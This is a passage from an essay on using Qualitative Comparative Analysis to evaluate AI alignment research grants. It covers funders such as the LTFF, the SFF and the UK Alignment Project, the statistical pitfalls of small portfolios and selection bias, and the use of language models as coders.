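The Alignment Project has the most uniform set of cases. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, which it lists publicly. All 60 are meant to be alignment research and went through the same selection process. But a government notice, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), dates the first awards to February 2026, so it is too early to know how the projects turned out.

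### Seventeen rated grants

None of these lists includes outcomes, so an evaluator would have to add them. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to do this for 28 LTFF grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He searched Google and two internet forums where people in the field often post, then judged how each grant had turned out.

| Judgment | Grants | Funding |
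|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Not evaluated because of a conflict of interest | 5 | $195,000 |

Sempere rated 17 of the 28 grants. Eleven of these, or 65 percent, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with very little information all failed, the rate would be 11 out of 23, or 48 percent. If they all succeeded, it would be 74 percent. These six grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rated ones.

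The six may not be failures, even though nobody could find any results. Sempere was at first inclined to count them as failures, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that the researchers had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

His grades are also relative to what he expected of each grant. He gave "more successful than expected" to a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, and "as successful as expected" to a $50,000 grant for a community center in Moscow. If he expected little from a speculative project and it achieved little, it would also be graded "as successful as expected". In QCA the outcome has to mean the same thing for every case, so these grades could not be used as scores without further work.

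Sempere observed that grantees with past experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. Past experience is the sort of condition a QCA would test, but he gives no counts. Experienced people may also leave more traces online, which would make their successes easier to find in a search.

Nobody outside the LTFF could use these ratings for a QCA, because Sempere published only the totals and two examples. He showed the full document to some of the fund's managers but did not publish it, partly because some of his judgments might be wrong and a public negative review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. A published truth table raises the same problem, because many rows have only one grant and anyone who knows the field could work out whose project failed.

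Other reviews of the LTFF and its successor do not give an outcome for each grant either. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* mentions a 2023 evaluation of the LTFF, after which Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, relied on the fund for its recommendations, but this is a judgment about the fund as a whole. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause, size and assessed impact, but researchers cannot build a truth table from such totals.

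### A grant, a person or a project

A grant is the simplest case to use because the funder already has a file on each one. But the SFF's list has seven general-support grants to FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, between 2022 and 2026. If FAR AI publishes an influential paper, the list cannot show which of the seven grants paid for it, and an evaluator who credited all of them would count one success seven times.

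Smaller funders also support the same people repeatedly. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) supported Ought, a nonprofit that wanted to apply alignment concepts to real-world uses, in two consecutive rounds and for largely the same reasons. Such grants are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent grants would. If half of a portfolio succeeds, five independent grants will all succeed by chance 3.1 percent of the time. If three of the five succeed or fail together, that probability rises to 12.5 percent.

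If the case is a person, several grants to one researcher become one case. Treating people as cases also suits grants that pay them to learn new skills. However, a newcomer at the first grant may be experienced by the third, so a single score for experience would be wrong for part of the period. Many grants also go to organizations whose staff change.

If the case is a project, the evaluator combines all the money behind one piece of work. This fits research best, but a general support grant does not name a project, so the funder would have to ask each organization how it spent the money. Projects also often have more than one funder.

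In the SFF's 2026 main round, 70 of the 115 entries name both Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as sources. Apollo Research, which studies AI scheming, is listed with $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz. The same project would therefore count as a tiny grant in an analysis of Tallinn's grants alone and as a substantial one in an analysis of Moskovitz's.

Cost sharing between funders makes grant size an even less useful condition. *Closing the LTFF*, the announcement by the fund's departing managers, describes a new funding program that uses the SFF's decision process. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so a funder's share depends on its budget as well as on what the project needs.

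Funders may also not know about each other's support. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of funding, describes grantees who apply to five sources with similar forms and outsiders who cannot tell whether a project is already fully funded. One condition in the invented portfolio was funding for a year or more. A foundation that scored this condition from its own files would record a six-month grant as short, even if another funder had paid the same researcher for the following year.

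Some money passes through two funders. The SFF's list includes three grants to the LTFF, worth about $2.8 million in total. Part of a project's LTFF money could therefore have come from Tallinn, even if the SFF's list doesn't name the project.

### Which results count, and when

Funders could use the number of papers as the outcome because papers are easy to count, but this would favor researchers who split their work into many papers and would leave out useful unpublished work. It would also give a paper that nobody read the same weight as one that changed how others work.

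Use of the research by AI companies is closer to what funders want, but companies may not say which research influenced them. Some companies also help fund the research. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* names Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its supporters. A company is more likely to hear about research it helps fund, so a link between company funding and company use would not show that the funding made the research better.

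Careers are a suitable outcome for training grants. A funder could check whether each funded person was working on alignment two years later. But as in the Polish and CDKN evaluations, analysing only funded people could not show how many would have entered the field without the money.

The ultimate aim is to reduce the risk from AI, and nobody can observe whether a single grant has done so. The results that can be measured may be far from this aim. For example, Robert Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 after it, but Sempere thought the deciding factor was probably whether they produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which he called uncertain and difficult to measure.

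The funder must also decide how long to wait before analyzing the grants. Sempere allowed at least two years. With the same delay, the Alignment Project's first grants could not be analyzed before February 2028, and some projects may need longer. The grants include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. An experiment on an existing AI system may be useful to others within months, while a mathematical result may not be applied for years. A single deadline would favor some fields over others, and field could then appear in the formula as a cause of success.

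Waiting longer causes a different problem, because AI changes in the meantime. Sempere published his ratings in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made large language models familiar to the public. An idea that looked unproductive then could since have become useful for language models, and a good result about an older kind of system could have lost its importance. An evaluator who rated those 28 grants today might judge the same work differently.

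The same condition can also mean different things in different years. According to *Closing the LTFF*, few other funders were making grants in AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, while several now run large programs. A newcomer with a small grant in 2018 may have had no other funder to apply to when the money ran out, whereas one in 2024 could have applied elsewhere. If an evaluator combines grants from both periods, one row of the truth table may contain projects that worked in very different circumstances. Adding the period as a condition would separate them but double the number of configurations.

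### Features that every funded project shares

Funders choose projects for qualities they expect to lead to success, which makes those qualities hard to study afterward. The UK AI Security Institute assessed every application to the Alignment Project for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. If 15 of the 60 funded projects succeed, all 15 will have had a team the assessors considered capable, so a capable team will have a necessity score of 15/15.

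The 45 failures will also have had capable teams. The coverage score for necessity is therefore only 15/60, which makes capability a trivial necessary condition. Capability may still matter, since the applicants without it might all have failed, but the funder rejected them and has no cases to compare. The institute also helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, which probably made the final proposals more alike.

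A feature can cause this problem even if some grants lack it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives some applicants a speculation grant, an early payment that also guarantees their application will be considered. According to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations, 82 of them with a speculation grant. If 20 of the 88 were successes and speculation grants had no effect, having one would still reach the usual necessity threshold of 0.9 about 87 percent of the time.

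Selection can also hide a condition that matters. Suppose a funder accepts every experienced researcher, but accepts newcomers only if their proposals are strong.

| Applicant | Chance of success | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, strong proposal | 80% | yes |
| Experienced, weak proposal | 40% | yes |
| Newcomer, strong proposal | 60% | yes |
| Newcomer, weak proposal | 10% | no |

If half of the funded experienced researchers had strong proposals, 60 percent of them will succeed on average, the same as the newcomers. Experience will appear to make no difference, although it adds 20 or 30 percentage points when the proposals are equally good. An evaluator could discover this by including proposal strength as a condition, but only if the funder kept its assessments. There would still be no cases of newcomers with weak proposals, because the funder didn't select any. That combination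 would be a logical remainder, and the parsimonious solution could depend on assuming that it leads to success.

Rejected applicants could fill this gap, and there are many of them. The LTFF accepted 37.4 percent of applications in the period up to April 2023, and the Alignment Project funded fewer than 8 percent in its first round. But the public lists contain only grants that the funders made or recommended.

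### When few grants succeed

Some funders expect most of their grants to fail, an approach called hits-based giving. EA Funds predicts that most grants from the Transformative AI Fund will yield little or nothing, and that an occasional "home run" will make up for the rest. Sempere found the LTFF's success rate of 30 to 40 percent intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

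When few grants succeed, QCA has few successful cases to compare. Suppose that 5 of 25 grants succeed and the evaluator uses four conditions, which give 16 possible configurations, each a row of the truth table. Each grant is in only one row, so at most five rows can contain a success. The other eleven or more contain only failures or no grants.

Those five rows may also contain failures. If the conditions are irrelevant and every configuration is equally common, each success has a 28 percent chance of being in a row without a failure. The analyst would therefore expect to lose three or four of the five successes to contradictory rows. But about 78 percent of the time, at least one success would be in a row without a failure, and QCA would return a formula for success based on irrelevant conditions.

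A row with several successes and no failures is better evidence. The next table gives the probability that grants chosen at random from the 25 would all be successes, before and after a correction for testing 16 rows.

| Grants in the row, all successes | Probability by chance | Corrected for 16 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.43% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.6% |

With this correction, a row must contain at least four of the portfolio's five successes to meet the usual 5 percent standard. That could happen if nearly all the successes came about in the same way. But evaluators often choose QCA because they expect several routes to success, and five successes split among two or three routes would leave too few on each to meet the standard.

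Explaining the failures is no easier, although there are 20 of them. Three grants chosen at random would all be failures half the time. A configuration named in advance would have to cover 11 grants, all of them failures, before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5 percent. The funder would therefore learn almost nothing from a formula for failure that covers three or four grants on each path.

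Success scores also cannot show how large a success was. Even a fuzzy score stops at 1, so a project that started a field of research would count no more than one that only just qualified as a full success. For a funder that relies on a few very large successes, this difference may matter more than the one between modest success and failure.

If the funder counted every grant that Sempere rated as doing at least as well as expected, it would have 11 successes among the 17 instead of 6. But a QCA using that lower threshold would look for what made grants meet expectations, and a funder that relies on a few very successful grants needs to know what made those grants far exceed expectations.

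## A workable design for a portfolio of alignment grants

A funder can set the conditions, scores and thresholds for the analysis before it knows how its grants turned out. In several of the evaluations described earlier, the evaluators set at least one of these afterwards, which made a good fit easier to find.

### A prediction and at most four conditions

The program officers should begin by writing down one outcome, at most four conditions and the formula they expect to find. For example, they might predict that other teams will use a project's results if an experienced lead is in contact with likely users, or if a newcomer has a clear question and a year of funding. A formula predicted in advance needs less evidence than one found by searching, because searching was about ten times as likely to produce a formula that fit the twelve invented grants by chance.

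Pattyn and colleagues advise evaluators to study few outcomes, because each one needs its own conditions and separate analyses of its presence and absence. Four conditions already give 16 possible configurations. A funder should keep whichever of the five candidates below would change its decisions.

| Condition | A grant scores 1 if, on the day of the award, |
|---|---|
| Experienced lead | the lead had already led two finished research projects |
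| Contact with likely users | a named person outside the team, who would use the results, had agreed to comment on the work at least every three months |
| Access to models and computing power | the team had written confirmation of every AI model and all the computing time its plan required |
| Long funding | committed money from all sources covered at least twelve months of work |
| Clear question | the proposal described a result that would show its main idea to be wrong |

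These are guesses about what matters. Only the first has some support, from Sempere's remark that grantees with relevant experience seemed to do better.

All the rules refer to the day of the award, so the funder can apply them to new applications. This also prevents effects of success, such as extensions or new contacts with users, from being mistaken for causes, which is a risk with two of CDKN's conditions.

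A mathematician who needs no AI model scores 1 on access, so the condition means that the team had all the access it needed. If nearly every grant scores 1, the funder should drop the condition.

Writing down rules also brings out disagreements. According to Pattyn and colleagues, the officers of the Kenyan and Tanzanian journalism funds had always considered applicants' experience but had no fixed criteria for it.

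The first conditions may prove inadequate. In the Hivos evaluation, the early list dealt mainly with the journalist and with the quality, reach and media echo of the work. It left many contradictory rows, which the evaluators could explain only by reading the articles and adding conditions about their content. A funder can also add conditions this way, but the new formula is then the result of a search. *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (Thomann and Maggetti, 2020) distinguishes studies that evaluate existing hypotheses from studies that build them from the data. A funder that does both should report the two formulas separately.

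### Which grants to include

The simplest rule is to include every research grant that ended in a fixed period, for example between two and five years ago. The analysis then includes successes and failures in their real proportions.

Picking equal numbers of successful and failed grants inflates consistency. Suppose a funder has 100 closed grants, 20 of them successful, and analyzes all the successes with a random 20 of the 80 failures. A configuration with ten successes and ten failures would keep all its successes but only two or three of its failures. Its consistency would rise from 0.50 to about 0.80, which passes the usual threshold. A funder with too many grants to study them all should choose grants by their conditions, taking some from every configuration, before anyone looks at the outcomes.

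The grants must also be similar enough to compare. Pattyn and colleagues analyzed Kenya and Tanzania separately because the Tanzanian fund concentrated on rural stories and the Kenyan one on high-impact subjects such as corruption and elections. Even within one country, the grants funded a mixture of newspaper articles, radio programs and documentaries, so they could score an outlet's reach only as national or local. A funder that combined mathematical proofs with experiments on language models would have the same problem, so it should analyze them separately or study only one kind.

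Where possible, the funder should add rejected applicants who did the work anyway, and make "received a grant" one of the four conditions. It already has their proposals, so raters can score them by the same rules. But applicants who carried on may have been unusually determined, and some will have found money elsewhere, so the funder has to ask how they paid for the work.

### Raters who do not know the outcome

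Two people should independently score the conditions using the application files, and other people should score the outcomes from later evidence, because a rater who knows a project succeeded may judge its research question to be clearer than it was. Alignment research is a small field, so raters will recognize some of the projects even without names. If they mark the ones they recognize, the officers can check whether the formula depends on those grants.

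The officers should set the calibration thresholds, the consistency threshold and the minimum number of grants per row before anyone combines the two sets of scores. TASO advises evaluators to justify and record the thresholds for conditions. A dated copy held by someone outside the foundation would show that nobody changed a threshold later to remove a contradiction.

The funder should then publish the truth table, the thresholds and the number of models it tried, because readers cannot test other choices if they see only the formula. A row with only one grant could identify a failed project, so future grant agreements can include permission to publish the scores. For existing grants, the funder could publish only the rows with several grants and give the full table to an outside reviewer. TASO estimates that a QCA takes three months if the data are ready and six if they need cleaning.

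### Language models as raters

Two raters scoring 200 grants on four conditions have to make 1,600 judgments, so a funder may want a language model to make some of them. *Testing the Potential*, a 2025 preprint, recommends a procedure for this and mentions QCA as one use. In its test, two open models, Qwen-QwQ-32B and Llama-4-maverick, sorted academic papers into theoretical categories. Their agreement with human coding was over 70 percent and reached 90.32 percent after an adjustment toward a reference distribution.

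If 90 percent of scores are right and the errors are independent, all four scores are right for only 66 percent of grants. In a portfolio of thirty, about ten grants would be in the wrong row of the truth table. At 70 percent accuracy, about 23 would be.

The accuracy of language models as coders depends heavily on the kind of judgment. A scoping review, *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, found agreement with human coders ranging from 36 to 99 percent. In one study it covers, ChatGPT-4 agreed with people over 80 percent of the time on descriptive themes such as "personal experience", but only about 30 percent on themes such as "fate". *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) tested seven models on 121 features in 567 texts, and all fell well below a reliable level. Long texts and graded distinctions were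 the hardest, so a model may do poorly at scoring a long proposal on a four-level rubric.

Concrete rules help both people and models. *Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* reports agreement of 0.74 between two models and 0.77 between human coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for categories with clear behavioral signs. A model is therefore more likely to count a lead's finished projects correctly than to judge correctly whether a question is clear.

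Agreement with people is also an imperfect test of a model's coding. Liu and Esbenshade (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five models and three trained coders apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages from teachers. The overlap between models' and people's codes was 0.30, compared with 0.52 between people. Yet an expert who did not know who had done the coding preferred the human version in 51.5 percent of comparisons and the model's in 48.5 percent, a difference well within chance. Conversely, Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, points out that a model can agree with human coders by relying on something that merely correlates with the concept. For example, it might score a proposal as having a clear question because the proposal is fluent.

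In *AI versus human coding of NIH grant abstracts* (2026), Alkhatib, Jiwa and colleagues had ChatGPT-4.0 and trained people describe the innovation in grant abstracts from an American program on opioid addiction. Human raters gave the model's descriptions 4.47 out of 5 for detail and the human ones 3.33. Longer descriptions tended to get higher ratings. The ratings measure the quality of a description, so they do not give an error rate for yes-or-no scores.

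A model may also know how a project turned out. *Large language models are democracy coders with attitudes* reports that two models' ratings of political regimes largely matched experts' ratings for many countries, and treats the models' access to huge amounts of information as an advantage. In a grant analysis, that access is a risk, because a model may have read about a successful project during training and recognize the idea even if an assistant has removed the names.

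Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how scoring errors affect conclusions. They had 18 language models repeat 37 scoring tasks from published social science, then used the scores to test 2,361 hypotheses by regression. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses and the small ones for half. Newer models may do better, but accuracy explained only 8 percent of the variation in risk, and the wording of the instructions less than 1 percent. An analyst who wanted a false positive could get one for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and wordings tested.

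In the same experiments, 100 human labels controlled false positives better than 100,000 labels from models. A funder with fewer than a hundred grants would therefore do best to have people score all of them. A funder with more could use a model as an extra rater, provided that the officers settle on the model and its instructions in advance and people score at least a hundred grants. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that asks the model each question ten times, takes the majority answer and sends doubtful cases to a person. This catches unstable answers, but not a wrong answer that the model gives all ten times.

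### Five checks on the formula

Once the officers have a formula, they should run these checks in order:

1. Run a permutation test that repeats the whole analysis, including any choice made after seeing the results.
2. Remove each grant in turn, then put it back with the opposite outcome.
3. Move each threshold to the next plausible value.
4. Compare the conservative, intermediate and parsimonious solutions.
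5. Read the files of the grants that contradict the formula.

Removing a grant is a less severe test than reversing its outcome. In the twelve invented grants, removing a grant changes the conservative formula only for grant 11, while reversing a grant's outcome changes it for nine of the twelve. Thomann and Maggetti explain that QCA is very sensitive to single cases because the truth table gives every configuration equal weight, however many cases it has.

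*ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) describes an R package that reruns a crisp-set analysis across a range of thresholds for the outcome, the conditions or both. Three plausible thresholds for the outcome and for each of three conditions would give 81 analyses. Toyoda presents the package as a way to explore how formulas change, not as a test of whether one is robust. A funder could misuse it by picking the most flattering analysis, so the funder should report how many of the 81 contain each path.

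Toyoda also describes a common pattern in which a stricter definition of success produces fewer paths, each with more conditions. Part of this pattern is mechanical, because a stricter definition leaves fewer successful rows, and rows without a successful neighbor cannot merge into shorter paths. The pattern therefore does not by itself show a funder that outstanding research needs more conditions than good research.

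The checks can also interact. In the invented portfolio, `E*F`, the path with an experienced lead and a year of funding, appears in the conservative solution and in both parsimonious models, so it looks more robust than `E*M`, which one of those models lacks. That apparent robustness depends on grant 12, which went to a newcomer who failed without feedback. If the officers remove it, a third parsimonious model appears, `E*M + m*F`, which does not contain `E*F`.

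When the officers read the contradictory files, they should write down what they find before changing any score, and apply every new rule to all the grants. If an experienced supervisor seems to explain why grant 10 succeeded and grant 11 failed, they need to check whether the other ten grants had one too.

### Twelve grants

With twelve grants, the analysis can use at most three conditions, according to the benchmarks Befani reprints, and the resulting formula is only a hypothesis. The formula should not change the funder's criteria by itself, but the officers can test it, unchanged, on the next twelve grants. If six of those succeed, including all four that fit the formula, the probability that four grants chosen at random would all have succeeded is 3 percent. That result would justify giving some preference to applications that fit the formula.

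A funder that rejects every newcomer because it believes experience is indispensable could revise that decision sooner. A few clear successes by newcomers, perhaps funded by someone else, would show that the belief is false. The officers need to check those scores carefully, but they do not need a large sample to refute a claim of necessity.

### Thirty grants

Thirty grants allow four or five conditions if success is not rare. If 15 of the grants succeed and the officers named a combination of conditions in advance, the probability that all five grants with that combination would succeed by chance is 2.1 percent. If the officers instead found the combination by searching all 16 combinations of four conditions, it would have to cover eight grants without a failure for the evidence to be at least as strong. The average combination would have only about two grants. If only six of the thirty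 grants succeeded, at least four of the six would need to have the same combination, again without a failure.

The cost of a change also matters. Suppose a funder usually gives six months of money and finds that, among grantees who had contact with users, all five with year-long grants succeeded, compared with 40 percent of those with shorter grants. Year-long grants cost about twice as much, so they produce more successes for the same money only if more than 80 percent of them succeed. If their true success rate were only 55 percent, five out of five would succeed 5 percent of the time. The funder could reasonably give a year of money to half of its next grantees who have contact with users, but should not yet do so for all of them.

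### A hundred grants or more

With a hundred grants, the funder can run a regression on the same scores and compare the results. Suppose 25 grants have both an experienced lead and contact with users, and 80 percent of them succeed. The other three combinations have 25 grants each and a success rate of 30 percent. A regression without an interaction term would estimate that each condition adds 25 percentage points, which wrongly implies that either one helps alone. A regression with an interaction term would detect the combined effect about four times in five.

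QCA describes this pattern more directly, but a fixed threshold can miss it. At a consistency threshold of 0.80, the successful combination passes only if at least 20 of its 25 grants succeed, which happens 62 percent of the time. At 0.75, it passes 78 percent of the time. If both methods identify the combination, the funder has good reason to ask experienced applicants to find a user before it funds them. If only QCA includes a condition, the officers should treat that condition as doubtful.

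Finn (2022) argues in *A qualitative assessment of QCA* that researchers can take less account of the details of each case as the number of cases grows. With a larger portfolio, the officers could still read the contradictory files and a random sample of the others. Their hundred grants may also include four kinds of research, in which case they have four portfolios of about twenty-five grants each.

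### Fewer than ten grants

With fewer than about ten grants, a funder should skip the truth table and compare pairs of grants. Pattyn and colleagues mention a technique for finding the most similar cases with different outcomes and the most different cases with the same outcome. If four of eight grants succeeded, there are 16 pairs of one success and one failure. The officers can count the conditions on which each pair differs and study the pairs that differ on the fewest.

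In the invented portfolio, grants 4 and 8 both had experienced leads and less than a year of funding, but only grant 4 had regular feedback, and only grant 4 succeeded. The officers would write a short case study of each, using emails, dated versions of the research plan and interviews with the teams. If grant 4's team dropped an unworkable experiment after a user's comment in the second month, the feedback probably helped, and the funder has a reason to arrange it for its next grantees. If the plan never changed after a meeting, the officers should look for another difference between the two projects, such as a dataset that only one of them had.
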